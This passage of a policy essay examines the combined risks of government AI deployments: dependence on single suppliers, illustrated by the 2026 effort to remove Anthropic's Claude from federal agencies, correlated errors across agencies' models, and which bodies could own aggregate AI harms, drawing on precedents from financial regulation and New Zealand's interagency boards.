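But the completed entries show why the field is useful. NEC, a Japanese company that makes facial recognition software, appears in nine entries from four parts of Homeland Security: Customs and Border Protection (CBP), ICE, the Transportation Security Administration and the Secret Service. According to the ICE entry, the agency accesses NEC's software through CBP and has no contract with NEC. A search of ICE's own contracts would therefore miss this dependence, and an exit clause in those contracts would not cover it.

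Other entries have the opposite problem. CBP lists five firms for its translation tool but not whose model does the translating. The Social Security Administration lists "Microsoft / OpenAI" for two tools, one of which already helps with vocational assessments in disability cases. "Copilot" is also a product name, and since September 2025 Microsoft has let some Copilot customers choose Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's. Counts of Copilot and Claude uses may therefore overlap.

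Naming more suppliers would help only if the inventory also recorded how much each one is used, which it doesn't. European financial regulators already require firms to file registers of their technology suppliers, so requiring such records is conceivable.

### The order to stop using Claude

In 2026 the US government tried to stop using Anthropic's AI everywhere at once, the best test so far of its dependence on one AI supplier. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic in late 2025 to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

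On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products.

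The civilian agencies acted quickly. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal hiring, blocked Claude at once. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buyer, suspended it on a shared AI platform it runs for other agencies. By the end of the next week, the Treasury had removed Claude from its systems. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise it, and Homeland Security's leadership asked for firewalls to block staff from using it. The court's order describes steps by thirteen civilian agencies.

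Anthropic's count was lower. FedScoop cites the company's head of public sector, who knew of six agencies that had ended their contracts or stopped using Claude. Ten more had contracts or used Claude through third parties. Neither count covers contractors. One Anthropic partner switched to a competing model to serve the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company because they were worried about the designation.

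These dates don't show how long the agencies needed to replace Claude, because blocking a website takes minutes. HHS announced that it would disable its version of Claude, and on 2 March it told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which implies that it did not already know its dependencies.

The test of the civilian agencies also ended early, when Judge Rita Lin suspended the ban on 26 March, four weeks after it began. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism. The Federal Communications Commission ordered Claude through the reseller Carahsoft in May and again in July, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026).

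The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and a challenge to that went to the appeals court in Washington. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as still open in November. Even Lin's rulings left the Pentagon free to change suppliers, so its exit continued throughout. That exit is the best evidence in the case of how long it takes to leave a supplier.

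### How long the Pentagon took

Claude had been the only large language model publicly known to be running on the military's classified networks, so the Pentagon's concentration score for that work would have been 10,000. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, as saying that, whatever the merits of the dispute, it was a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model".

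In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer expected to need more than a month just to begin replacing Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On 10 September, already past the deadline, Michael said about 90% of the classified work had moved. The rest took until October. According to *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese report based on the BBC's coverage, officials had confirmed by 12 October that use had stopped, while several of the BBC's sources said Claude was still in use in early October, including in operations against Iran. Those accounts are hard to reconcile with Michael's statement that all the work on Maven, the military's main system for analysing intelligence, had moved months earlier.

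The exit therefore took a little over seven months, against a limit of six. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains what was likely to take the time. A source close to Palantir, the defence software company that hosted Claude on the classified networks, called swapping the models themselves simple. The slow parts are disconnecting each piece of software built around the old model, getting the new one through security reviews and retraining staff. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, worried that staff would be slightly more likely to trust the new model too much early on, because they would still be checking for Claude's familiar mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

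These were favourable conditions for leaving. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with the move. OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. The Pentagon had also set its own deadline, so it could miss it without losing anything. And its copies of Claude would have kept working even if Anthropic had disappeared. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. (The appeals court's majority nevertheless took seriously the prospect of AI models shutting down in the middle of an operation.)

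A customer that reaches a model through the company's own service loses access if the company disables it. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for all customers, according to *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that, ten days later, parts of the National Security Agency had lost access to Mythos 5. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) dates the order to 12 June and the models' return to 1 July. Customers had about a day's notice and were without the models for nearly three weeks.

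In the worst case, combining the two episodes, *T* is seven months and *N* is one day. I wouldn't treat seven months as typical, because approvals on classified networks are unusually slow and an agency in a real emergency would skip steps. But six months' notice is probably too short for a system as deeply embedded as the Pentagon's, even with a cooperative supplier and replacements ready.

The government caused the shocks in these cases. A presidential post affected every federal user of Claude at once, and an export order did the same to everyone using Anthropic's two most advanced models. Analysts of shared suppliers usually worry about bankruptcy or cyberattacks, but agencies might sensibly also count political disputes among the risks of concentration, and a supplier's financial health does not predict those.

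Other agencies may not learn much from this. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that the Pentagon, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and GSA did not systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases, because their policies did not require it. All four agreed to change that. The first thing to ask for would be a record of how many weeks each classified system took to move.

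### Discounts

GSA signs government-wide deals with AI companies through its OneGov programme. Anthropic's first deal gave agencies Claude for $1 per user. On 27 October, about two weeks after the reports that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, GSA announced a replacement deal with a 40% discount on usage and no minimum purchase, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). OpenAI had switched to charging by usage a month earlier. Google was still offering Gemini for $0.47 per agency, an offer due to expire on 15 November.

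Prices this low make spending a useless basis for the index. If all 56 agencies in the inventory had taken Google's offer, they would have paid $26.32 in total, and Google's share of federal AI spending would have rounded to zero no matter how much civil servants used Gemini.

Cheap introductory offers also create dependence before anybody has to budget for the product. FedScoop describes agencies as contending with "dependency on promotional pricing". When the offer ends, an office that learned to work with a chatbot at a dollar per person has to choose between paying the new price and retraining its staff on something else, and its bargaining position is at its weakest. The new terms bind agencies less than they might have, because an agency with no minimum purchase can leave without paying for something it doesn't use.

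Charging by usage is clearly better for measurement than subscriptions, because the bill shows how much each agency uses each supplier's models. GSA could add up those bills to calculate each supplier's share of use across agencies, and could estimate electricity use from the same token counts. However, Gartner warns that charging by usage makes costs hard to predict, and an analyst at Forrester, another market research firm, points out that a few heavy users can run up much of the bill.

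GSA is in a good position to do this because executive orders in March and April 2025 directed agencies to consolidate their buying there, as GAO describes. Consolidation could also make concentration worse. If GSA negotiates steep discounts with a handful of large companies, an agency that wants a different supplier has to pay more and do its own paperwork.

### Ten agencies and the same mistakes

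A shared supplier can do harm without failing or raising its prices. If its model is wrong about certain people, it will tend to be wrong about them everywhere it is used. The earlier example of three benefit programmes compared unrelated mistakes with identical ones, but with more agencies, partly correlated mistakes matter a great deal.

Suppose a million eligible people all apply to ten agencies, and each agency wrongly refuses 5% of them. Every row of this table has 500,000 wrong refusals in total.

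| Whom each agency wrongly refuses | People refused by at least one agency | People refused by all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of applicants, at random | 401,000 | practically none |
| Half of the 10% with unusual files, at random | 99,900 | 98 |
| Five in six of the 6% with the most unusual files, at random | 60,000 | 9,700 |
| The same 5% every time | 50,000 | 50,000 |

The chance that all ten agencies refuse the same person is about one in ten trillion (0.05¹⁰) if their mistakes are unrelated, and one in twenty if their mistakes are identical. In the middle rows, the agencies all run different systems and decide separately, but they all make more mistakes on the same kind of file. This shared weakness is enough for all ten to refuse up to 9,700 people.

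The shared model does better in the first column of numbers. If mistakes are unrelated, 401,000 people suffer at least one wrong refusal, eight times as many as when mistakes are identical. Anyone who wants as few people as possible to have a grievance should therefore prefer one model for everybody, though someone who thinks each wrong refusal is equally bad should be indifferent between the rows. A shared mistake is also easier to fix, because one correction reaches all ten agencies.

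I think these arguments fail for benefits, because losing ten benefits is more than ten times as bad as losing one. A family refused food assistance can get by for a while on housing support, but not if the same software has refused that too. Creel and Hellman (2022) argue more broadly in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an arbitrary decision by one institution need not wrong anyone, but the same arbitrary rule applied across many institutions can shut a person out of a whole range of opportunities. The shared model is fine for something like sorting emails, where the tenth error hurts a person no more than the first.

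Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that a shared tool can be worse for everyone even when it is the most accurate one available. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, two firms hire from the same pool of candidates, and each can rank them with its own recruiters or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to choose takes the next candidate on the same ranking, so the same errors can affect both hires. If the firms used separate recruiters, the second firm would judge the remaining candidates independently and make different mistakes. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under some conditions, both firms will choose the algorithm and together hire worse candidates than if it had never existed.

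The theorem doesn't transfer directly to the benefits case, since agencies don't compete for claimants. A shared tool also isn't bad for all applicants. Peng and Garg (2024) modelled a larger job market in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* and found that employers tend to end up with less suitable people, but more applicants get their first choice of job. The mechanism behind the theorem does carry over to government, where each buyer sensibly picks the best tool for its own purposes and the buyers collectively do worse.

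### How often models err alike

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed a measure of this problem, which they call outcome homogenization. It is the rate at which every system fails the same person, divided by the rate expected if the failures were unrelated. If two agencies each wrongly refuse 5% of applicants and their errors are unrelated, both will refuse 0.25%. If the errors fall only on the 10% of applicants with unusual files, and each agency independently refuses half of them, both will refuse 2.5%, and the ratio is 10. If the agencies make identical mistakes, the ratio is 20.

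They then tested whether sharing parts makes systems fail the same people. Sharing training data reliably had this effect, but sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, gave mixed results that depended on how developers adapted it. The effects were generally larger for individuals than for demographic groups. An agency's fairness test that compares error rates between groups could therefore find nothing wrong even if every system failed the same individuals.

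In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) studied commercial models on 11 datasets of text, images and speech and found that every available model misclassified some of the same people. When a company improved its model, the gains went mostly to people whom at least one other model already classified correctly.

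Large language models seem to be converging too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one set of test questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company were more alike, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies. Two very accurate models will often agree because both are usually right, so Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used a measure that corrects for accuracy in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

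Although the 60% figure is above a third, it doesn't prove that the models learned the same mistake from the same data, because people and models are both more likely to choose some wrong answers than others. The figure also has no direct equivalent in a benefits office, where a claim has only one wrong answer, so two tools that both get it wrong always agree. An agency needs to know how often both tools are wrong, which the figure doesn't show. Both studies also used models from before 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes on the same questions but, based on the studies' findings, the mistakes that remain may well overlap more.

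If they are right, buying from several companies protects an agency from outages much better than from shared errors. Ten agencies with ten different suppliers would score 1,000 on the concentration index, but a reader could not tell from that score which row of the table of refusals they were in.

The ten agencies could check fairly cheaply whether their tools make the same mistakes. They could write a few thousand made-up claims with known correct answers, including plenty of unusual ones, such as claims from applicants with two surnames or gaps in their work history. Each agency would run the claims through its own tool, and someone would count the ones that every tool got wrong. No real person's data would have to leave any agency. Because the agencies' eligibility rules differ, the test would work best for the steps they share, such as reading a medical record or matching an identity.

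The other protection is a second opinion independent of the model, which claimants get if they can appeal to a person who reviews the file afresh. The opinion is less independent if that person starts from the tool's recommendation. Of the 115 high-impact uses in *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it*, 14 have an appeal process in place. Agencies reported that an appeal process was in progress for 56 and not applicable or ruled out by law for 26, and left the question blank for the other 19.

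## Giving the total an owner

Someone would have to write the made-up claims, collect every agency's results and notice that all ten tools had refused the same applicants. Someone would also have to add up the megawatt-hours and the suppliers' shares. No agency has that job now, and an agency that took it on unasked would be spending its own budget on other agencies' problems.

The combined harms of separate AI deployments could have an owner, meaning a named person or body with the duty to watch and limit the total. Governments have appointed such owners for pandemics, homelessness, carbon emissions and bank crises, and most of these owners belong to one of five types.

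| Owner | What it can see | What it can order | Whom it answers to | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead department | Its own field, plus what other departments tell it | Its own staff | Its minister | Other departments go their own way |
| Central budget or digital office | Whatever it makes agencies report | Reporting and spending rules | The president or prime minister | It loses interest or redefines the total |
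| Council of agencies | What its members bring up | Usually nothing | Its chair | No member raises a harm that isn't its own |
| Joint board with its own money | Its members' records | Its own staff and budget | One minister | Ministers change the policies it depends on |
| Independent overseer | What the law lets it demand | Often nothing beyond publishing | Parliament and the public | It gives warnings that nobody has to act on |

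### Why cooperation fades

The phrase "joined-up government" caught on in Britain after 1997, when Tony Blair's government set up units for problems, such as rough sleeping, that no single department was responsible for. Christopher Pollitt's *Joined-up Government* (2003), a survey of the research, lists benefits including fewer contradictory policies and less duplicated work. It also reports that accountability becomes less clear, results are harder to measure, and staff spend a lot of time keeping the arrangements going.

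The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf explained why departments that cooperate can still miss a combined harm. He distinguished negative from positive coordination. In negative coordination, one ministry drafts a proposal and the others check it only for damage to their own programmes. In positive coordination, ministries look for the best combination of all their options. Positive coordination is rarer because the number of combinations grows so quickly. If forty agencies each choose between two AI models, there are 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion.

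Negative coordination would let nearly every AI deployment through. A claims tool that draws half a megawatt doesn't harm any Treasury programme, so the Treasury has no reason to object, and neither does any other department.

Goodwill doesn't make up for missing authority either. In 2004 Australia began opening Indigenous Coordination Centres, which put staff from several departments in one office to serve Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities. *You Win Some, You Lose Some* (2011), a study of the centres by Janine O'Flynn and her co-authors, found that staff still worked for their home departments, with separate programmes and reporting, and that head offices kept most of the decisions. Where a centre did work well, it was usually because of an unusually capable local manager. Managers move on, so this is a fragile basis for monitoring a total over many years.

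### A lead department

The UK Government assigns each risk in its national security risk assessment to a lead department, which plans for it. The Department of Health and Social Care led on pandemics, although a pandemic also disrupts schools, borders and businesses, which are other departments' responsibility. In July 2024 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended abolishing this model for emergencies that affect the whole system. According to a summary by NHS Providers (2024), which represents health service trusts, the reason was that a single department has little ability to coordinate or direct policy across government. The inquiry wanted the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, to lead instead. The Cabinet Office would monitor other departments' readiness, help them correct problems and take unresolved ones to ministers.

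Ministers refused to abolish lead departments, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*. The UK Government (2025) gave good reasons for this in an update on its response to the inquiry. The department that deals with a sector every day has the contacts, expertise and tools, and a second team at the centre would leave people unsure whom to deal with. The government added the Cabinet Office as co-leader of each whole-system risk. In a national power cut, for instance, the energy department would work with the grid operator to restore supply, other departments would handle the effects on their own sectors, and the Cabinet Office would coordinate. The government now has plans for each catastrophic risk, with indicative thresholds for when the Cabinet Office takes over.

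Those arrangements are for emergencies, but the combined harms of AI mostly build up slowly. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 slow risks, including AI and the dominance of a few technology companies. It puts two companies' share of UK cloud computing at 70–90%, lists higher energy consumption among AI's effects, and notes that the AI and dominance risks reinforce each other because large technology companies tend to own the leading AI tools. Neither entry assigns its risk to a department. Each gives examples of measures that may help, with a general warning that these may not be current policy.

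The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) is the nearest thing to a lead department. It keeps a register of AI risks to national security, defence, the economy and society, according to a minister's written answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. The register is a start, but DSIT has no power to tell the tax authority to use a smaller model, and the political pressure is towards more AI use. Public Sector Executive's *UK puts AI at the heart of government with new taskforce* reports that the Prime Minister's new AI Taskforce exists to speed up adoption across government. Cyber security is a better precedent because DSIT's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026) separates accountability for government-wide risk from accountability for each organisation's own risk.

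### A central budget or digital office

OMB writes agencies' AI rules, compiles their inventory and reviews their budget requests before they reach Congress, which gives it power over them that no department has. It has also been responsible for a similar total before. In 2010 OMB began making agencies count their data centres and close the ones they didn't need, and in 2016 it told them to bring the sites' power usage effectiveness down to 1.5 or less by the end of fiscal 2018. Agencies closed more than 6,000 sites and reported savings in the billions of dollars. Then in 2019 OMB narrowed its definition of a data centre. That removed about 2,000 facilities from the count, according to a 2020 GAO report, although their servers presumably used as much electricity as before.

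Cross-agency priority goals show that a central office can fall short when it has to keep this up across many subjects. Since 2011, Congress has required OMB to set four-year goals for problems that span agencies, review progress every quarter and publish the results. The goals must cover five areas of management, including IT. GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2025) found that OMB published the goals that began in 2022 months late and left out IT and federal property.

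The next round has gone worse. OMB published a management agenda with eight goals and 30 objectives in December 2025. By June 2026 it had not identified which of them were the cross-agency goals, according to a GAO audit from that month, *Government Performance Management* (2026). GAO asked OMB in December and March and got no answer. So nobody outside OMB could tell which goals were subject to the law's requirements, including a new one that each goal have two leaders, one from the president's office and one from an agency.

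By July 2025, agencies had dealt with all 53 recommendations that GAO made to them under the 2011 law, implementing 51. OMB had not fully implemented 18 of its 61, and 15 of those 18 concerned issues that cut across agencies. Apparently the agencies fixed their internal problems, but problems that spanned several agencies stayed open.

A few cross-agency goals did succeed. For a companion report, GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2026), auditors talked to 14 people, mostly former officials who had run the system and so may be inclined to think well of it. They named faster infrastructure permits as a success, because that goal had clear leaders and sustained funding, and a permanent council later took over the work. Customer service goals lasted through several administrations because the public notices bad service. Other goals stalled when a new president arrived, when roles were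 unclear or when political appointees wrote the goal without the staff who would carry it out. Several participants added that oversight was also scattered, because congressional committees each follow their own agencies and inspectors general seldom look at anything that involves more than one.

A total for AI harms would share the weaknesses of the goals that stalled. Few voters will notice that forty agencies use the same supplier, at least until it fails. Britain's programme for shared back-office systems has had similar problems. Although the Cabinet Office oversees it, the National Audit Office found uncertainty over whether departments would commit to it and who would pay (Horton, 2026, *NAO warns shared services strategy may fall short of promised benefits*).

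### A council of agencies

The US Chief AI Officers Council is the obvious candidate to take responsibility for the federal AI totals. The Biden administration created it in 2024, and the Trump administration kept it but changed its purpose, which Denford and colleagues describe as a shift from "governance-led adoption" to "adoption-led governance". The emphasis under Biden was on common procedures, inventories and safeguards, while success under Trump means getting systems into use, with risk management supporting that aim.

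They also compared the members' careers. Only 19% of the Biden-era members had come from another government job, against 89% of the current ones. These percentages are based on 17 and nine people, respectively, and the list of nine is doubtful. It cannot be the whole council, because OMB's rules make the chief AI officer of every large agency a member. It also includes a Justice Department official who left the role in early 2025, according to GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*.

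The change of emphasis matters less for combined harms than it might seem, because the council's job was coordination in both versions. The Chief AI Officers Council's website lists only coordination and shared resources as the council's purposes. OMB's April 2025 memo excluded AI in national security systems, and so much of the Pentagon's use, from the council's remit. It also had the council expire after five years unless OMB's director extends it. The council cannot refuse a purchase or spend money on agencies' behalf, and it answers to its chair, the federal chief information officer, who works at OMB. According to MeriTalk, the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan proposed making the council the "primary venue" for cooperation between agencies, but that cooperation was on adopting AI.

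A council also needs members, but of the 25 agencies and bureaus on GovCIO Media's roster of 19 October 2026, six had no known chief AI officer and seven had only an acting one. The six include Homeland Security, Justice and the Social Security Administration, which decides disability claims. Veterans Affairs, which has more high-impact AI uses than any other agency, had an acting one. An acting official has little reason to start a dispute with other agencies about their suppliers. Stanford HAI's *Federal AI Leadership and Compliance* (2025) notes that reviews of three earlier federal AI directives had also found weak and inconsistent implementation.

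In October President Trump announced a more powerful group, the Super Intelligence Force (a September order had agencies replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence"). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group, which reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The members Trump named include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and Emil Michael, who oversaw the Pentagon's exit from Anthropic. They could settle disputes between agencies quickly. Their stated task is to coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI while protecting Americans' interests. That could cover combined harms, but it doesn't require anyone to look for them. The group also depends on one president's attention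 and may not last without it.

Councils can do better when their members share a numerical target. GAO's participants praised the US Interagency Council on Homelessness and the housing and veterans departments' joint goal of reducing the number of homeless veterans to 35,000 by 2013. The departments missed the goal, with more than 55,000 veterans still homeless that January, but the count had fallen from about 74,000 in 2010 and reached about 33,000 in 2024. Each department contributed something the other lacked, with the housing department providing rent vouchers and Veterans Affairs supplying case workers. In March 2025 President Trump ordered the homelessness council cut back to the minimum the law requires.

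### A joint board with its own money

New Zealand has gone furthest in making the heads of several agencies jointly responsible for results. In 2012 its government picked ten stubborn problems, such as crime and long-term reliance on welfare, set a public five-year target for each, and held the heads of the relevant agencies jointly responsible for meeting it. *Interagency Performance Targets* (2017), by Rodney Scott and Ross Boyd, reported that all ten problems had improved markedly. Some of that improvement might have happened anyway, since crime was falling in many rich countries, and Scott and Boyd may not be neutral about a programme they worked on. A new government dropped the targets in early 2018.

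The Public Service Act 2020 created a more durable arrangement, the interdepartmental executive board, made up of chief executives from several departments who are jointly responsible to one minister. The board can employ staff and manage its own funding, so its work doesn't depend on what each department can spare. From 2021, the Border Executive Board brought together six agencies, including customs, health and transport, to manage the border as one system during the pandemic.

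In 2018 ten New Zealand agencies formed a joint venture against family and sexual violence, without the legal basis of an executive board. The Auditor-General reported in 2021 that the agencies were unclear about their roles and the joint venture was not yet working well enough. Partly because of these problems, the government turned it into an executive board the next year.

The closest precedent for a body overseeing the combined harms of AI deployments is the climate board that New Zealand set up in 2022 to monitor the country's plan for cutting emissions and advise ministers on it. Its members ran the departments responsible for transport, farming, energy and buildings, where the emissions come from. But a board of officials can't overrule ministers. At the end of 2023 a new government abolished the discount for buyers of low-emission cars, one of the plan's main transport measures. An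 AI board would probably have more freedom, because voters rarely care which model a benefits office uses. Its members could see one another's contracts and pay for the shared error tests themselves. But they would still be judging their own purchases, and chief executives who all like the same supplier are unlikely to report it as a problem.

### An independent overseer

The Netherlands gave a version of this job to its data protection authority, which buys almost no AI. The tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring algorithm, and the scandal brought down the government in January 2021. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million over the benefits case and €3.7 million over a fraud blacklist. In 2023 the government made the data protection authority the coordinator of algorithm oversight,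 with a budget of €1 million that was to rise to €3.6 million by 2026.

As coordinator, the authority looks for risks that cut across sectors, helps other regulators agree on common guidance, and publishes a report on the country's AI risks about twice a year. It did not take over other regulators' powers. It can still fine an organisation that breaks privacy law, but it cannot order a hospital or a ministry to change supplier just because too many others use the same one.

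Even so, the authority has done a version of the shared error test. Before the October 2025 election, it gave four companies' chatbots the profiles of voters from across the political spectrum and asked them which party to vote for. In 56% of the answers, the chatbots put one of the same two parties first, largely regardless of the profile. Each company might have found a slant in its own product, but only somebody testing all four would find that they favored the same parties. The authority advised people not to use chatbots for voting advice and called on the companies to prevent it, which was all it could do.

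Agencies' records also limit what the overseer can see. The Netherlands Court of Audit found 433 AI systems across 70 government organisations in 2024. Only about 5% appeared in the public register of algorithms, so an overseer relying on the register would have missed nearly all of them. For more than half of the systems, the organisation had not assessed the risks.

### Watching the whole financial system

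Governments have tried harder in finance than in any other field to make someone responsible for combined harm, because the 2008 crisis came from banks that had each looked sound on their own. Suppose ten banks each have £100 billion of assets and £5 billion of capital, which is the owners' money that absorbs losses. Each must keep capital of at least 5% of its assets. If prices fall by 1%, each bank has £99 billion of assets and £4 billion of capital. That capital supports only £80 billion of assets, so each bank prudently sells £19 billion.

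A supervisor looking at any one bank would approve, but the ten banks together are selling £190 billion. If that pushes prices down another 1%, each bank loses a further £0.8 billion, has £3.2 billion of capital left and must shrink to £64 billion. *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* (2009), by Markus Brunnermeier and others, centres on the argument that steps that make each bank safer can bring down the system.

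Before the crisis, many large banks had bought protection against losses on their securities from the same insurance group, AIG, which made each of them look safer. In September 2008 AIG could not meet its obligations, and the Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion to keep it going. AIG's federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, mainly oversaw savings banks.

Congress responded in 2010 by creating the Financial Stability Oversight Council. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and its ten voting members include the heads of the Federal Reserve and the main financial regulators. The same law created an Office of Financial Research, which can demand data from firms for the council. The council has two main powers. By a two-thirds vote that includes the chair, it can place a large financial company that isn't a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision. It can also recommend stricter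 rules to a regulator, which must adopt them or explain in writing why it won't.

The council used the first power on four companies: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. GE Capital sold more than half its assets, and the council released it in 2016 once it was no longer a danger to the system, which is arguably the best result in any of these cases. MetLife sued, and a federal judge ruled for it in 2016, partly because the council had not considered what the designation would cost the company. The next administration dropped the appeal. The council released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, which left no company under the power. The Treasury also cut the research office's staff by about a third.

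The power to recommend had more effect than its wording suggests. In 2012 the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission could not get a majority of the commission to support tighter rules on money market funds, which investors had fled in 2008. The council published draft recommendations that November, and the commission passed its own rules in 2014. Those rules were too weak to stop investors from fleeing some of the same kinds of funds in March 2020, when the Federal Reserve had to step in again. GAO suggested in 2016 that Congress consider whether the council's powers matched its mission.

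The council's main defect is that its members are the regulators whose gaps it is supposed to find, and its chair sits in the president's cabinet, so its priorities can change with each election. In December 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent steered it towards economic growth and lighter regulation. The council also set up a working group on AI.

Britain's equivalent is the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which Parliament gave legal status in 2013. It has thirteen members: six from the Bank, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority, five outside experts and a Treasury official without a vote. It can order the bank supervisors to use certain tools, and it can make recommendations that they must either follow or explain why they haven't. It can also make recommendations to anyone else. It publishes a record of its meetings and a twice-yearly financial stability report,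 and its members answer questions from a committee of MPs.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee can require banks to hold a buffer of extra capital against all their UK lending. It raises the buffer when lending is booming and lowers it in a downturn. In March 2020, as the pandemic took hold, it cut the buffer from 1% to zero, which it estimated would support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses. No single bank's supervisor would have had a reason to do that, since each bank on its own was safer with the buffer.

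The committee changed its mortgage recommendation from a limit on each lender to a limit on the total. In 2014 it recommended that loans of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income make up no more than 15% of each lender's new mortgages. Lenders kept a margin below that limit, so the national share stayed well under 15%. In July 2025 the committee recommended letting individual lenders exceed 15% as long as the whole market did not.

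In 2018 the committee looked at how pension funds used borrowing to invest in government bonds and asked for closer monitoring. But it lacked power over the funds, which had other regulators, and many of the investment vehicles were in Ireland and Luxembourg. When bond prices collapsed in September 2022, the funds had to sell bonds to raise cash, which pushed prices down further, and the Bank bought £19.3 billion of bonds to stop the fall. The committee then recommended a minimum level of resilience for the funds.

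The British committee has done more than the American council. It can give orders, it has independent members, and Parliament gave it a standing duty that doesn't depend on who is in the Treasury. British law also bars it from doing significant harm to the financial sector's ability to contribute to growth, so it had to weigh costs from the start, whereas the American council learned in court that it had to. An assessment of AI in finance that the committee published in April 2025 warned that firms relying on the same few models could misjudge risks together. So the correlated errors of AI in British finance already have something close to an owner.

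### Whether anyone needs to own the total

There is a reasonable argument that nobody needs to own the total, because energy regulators already watch the grid, competition authorities watch dominant companies, and cyber agencies watch outages and attacks. For electricity this is largely right. A grid operator can see the whole load, including private customers that no federal AI office would count, and governments are giving operators more control over it. A 2025 Texas law, for example, lets the state's grid operator cut off new customers of 75 megawatts or more in an emergency. An owner for the government's AI electricity use would only need to tell agencies and grid operators how much the government is using.

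The argument is weaker for dependence on a shared supplier. A competition authority asks whether a company is abusing its market power, but a cheap, fair and excellent supplier can still leave forty agencies stranded if it fails, as the Pentagon's months-long exit from Claude suggests. No existing regulator is responsible for checking whether tools in different departments refuse the same people. Before 2008, American finance had more regulators than it has now, each with a defined area of responsibility, but these regulators, including AIG's, did not prevent the financial crisis.

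The administration objects that central controls slow useful work. When the White House (2025) announced OMB's current AI rules, the federal chief information officer blamed agencies' lag in adopting AI largely on unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated buying procedures. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) reports that officials at 10 of 12 agencies said existing federal policy could get in the way. GSA, NASA and Veterans Affairs described delays in getting security approval for commercial products. Delays also harm people, including claimants who wait longer for a decision.

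This criticism would be fair if the owner had to approve each purchase again, but none of the more successful owners does that. They watch a total and act when it moves. The Financial Policy Committee doesn't approve loans, and New Zealand's boards don't sign off each department's projects. Too little central ownership can also cause obstruction. In the same GAO report, officials at Veterans Affairs said that privacy policy can stop agencies from sharing information, which prevents them from working together on the risks of generative AI. A body with authority over several agencies could fix that policy, which a single agency can't do.

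A remaining worry is that agencies will stop caring about the total once a central body is responsible for it. British ministers kept lead departments for a similar reason, and one of GAO's participants insisted that lasting change "cannot be a center-of-government initiative". The cases partly support this worry. Goals that the centre wrote alone tended to fade, and the pension regulators did not tighten up just because the Bank had noticed a risk. The remedy in each case was to share responsibility and make clear who was responsible for what. Supervisors remain responsible for each bank while the committee is responsible for the system, and supervisors must follow the committee's recommendations or explain in writing why they have not. Having to respond makes it hard for an agency to forget about the total.

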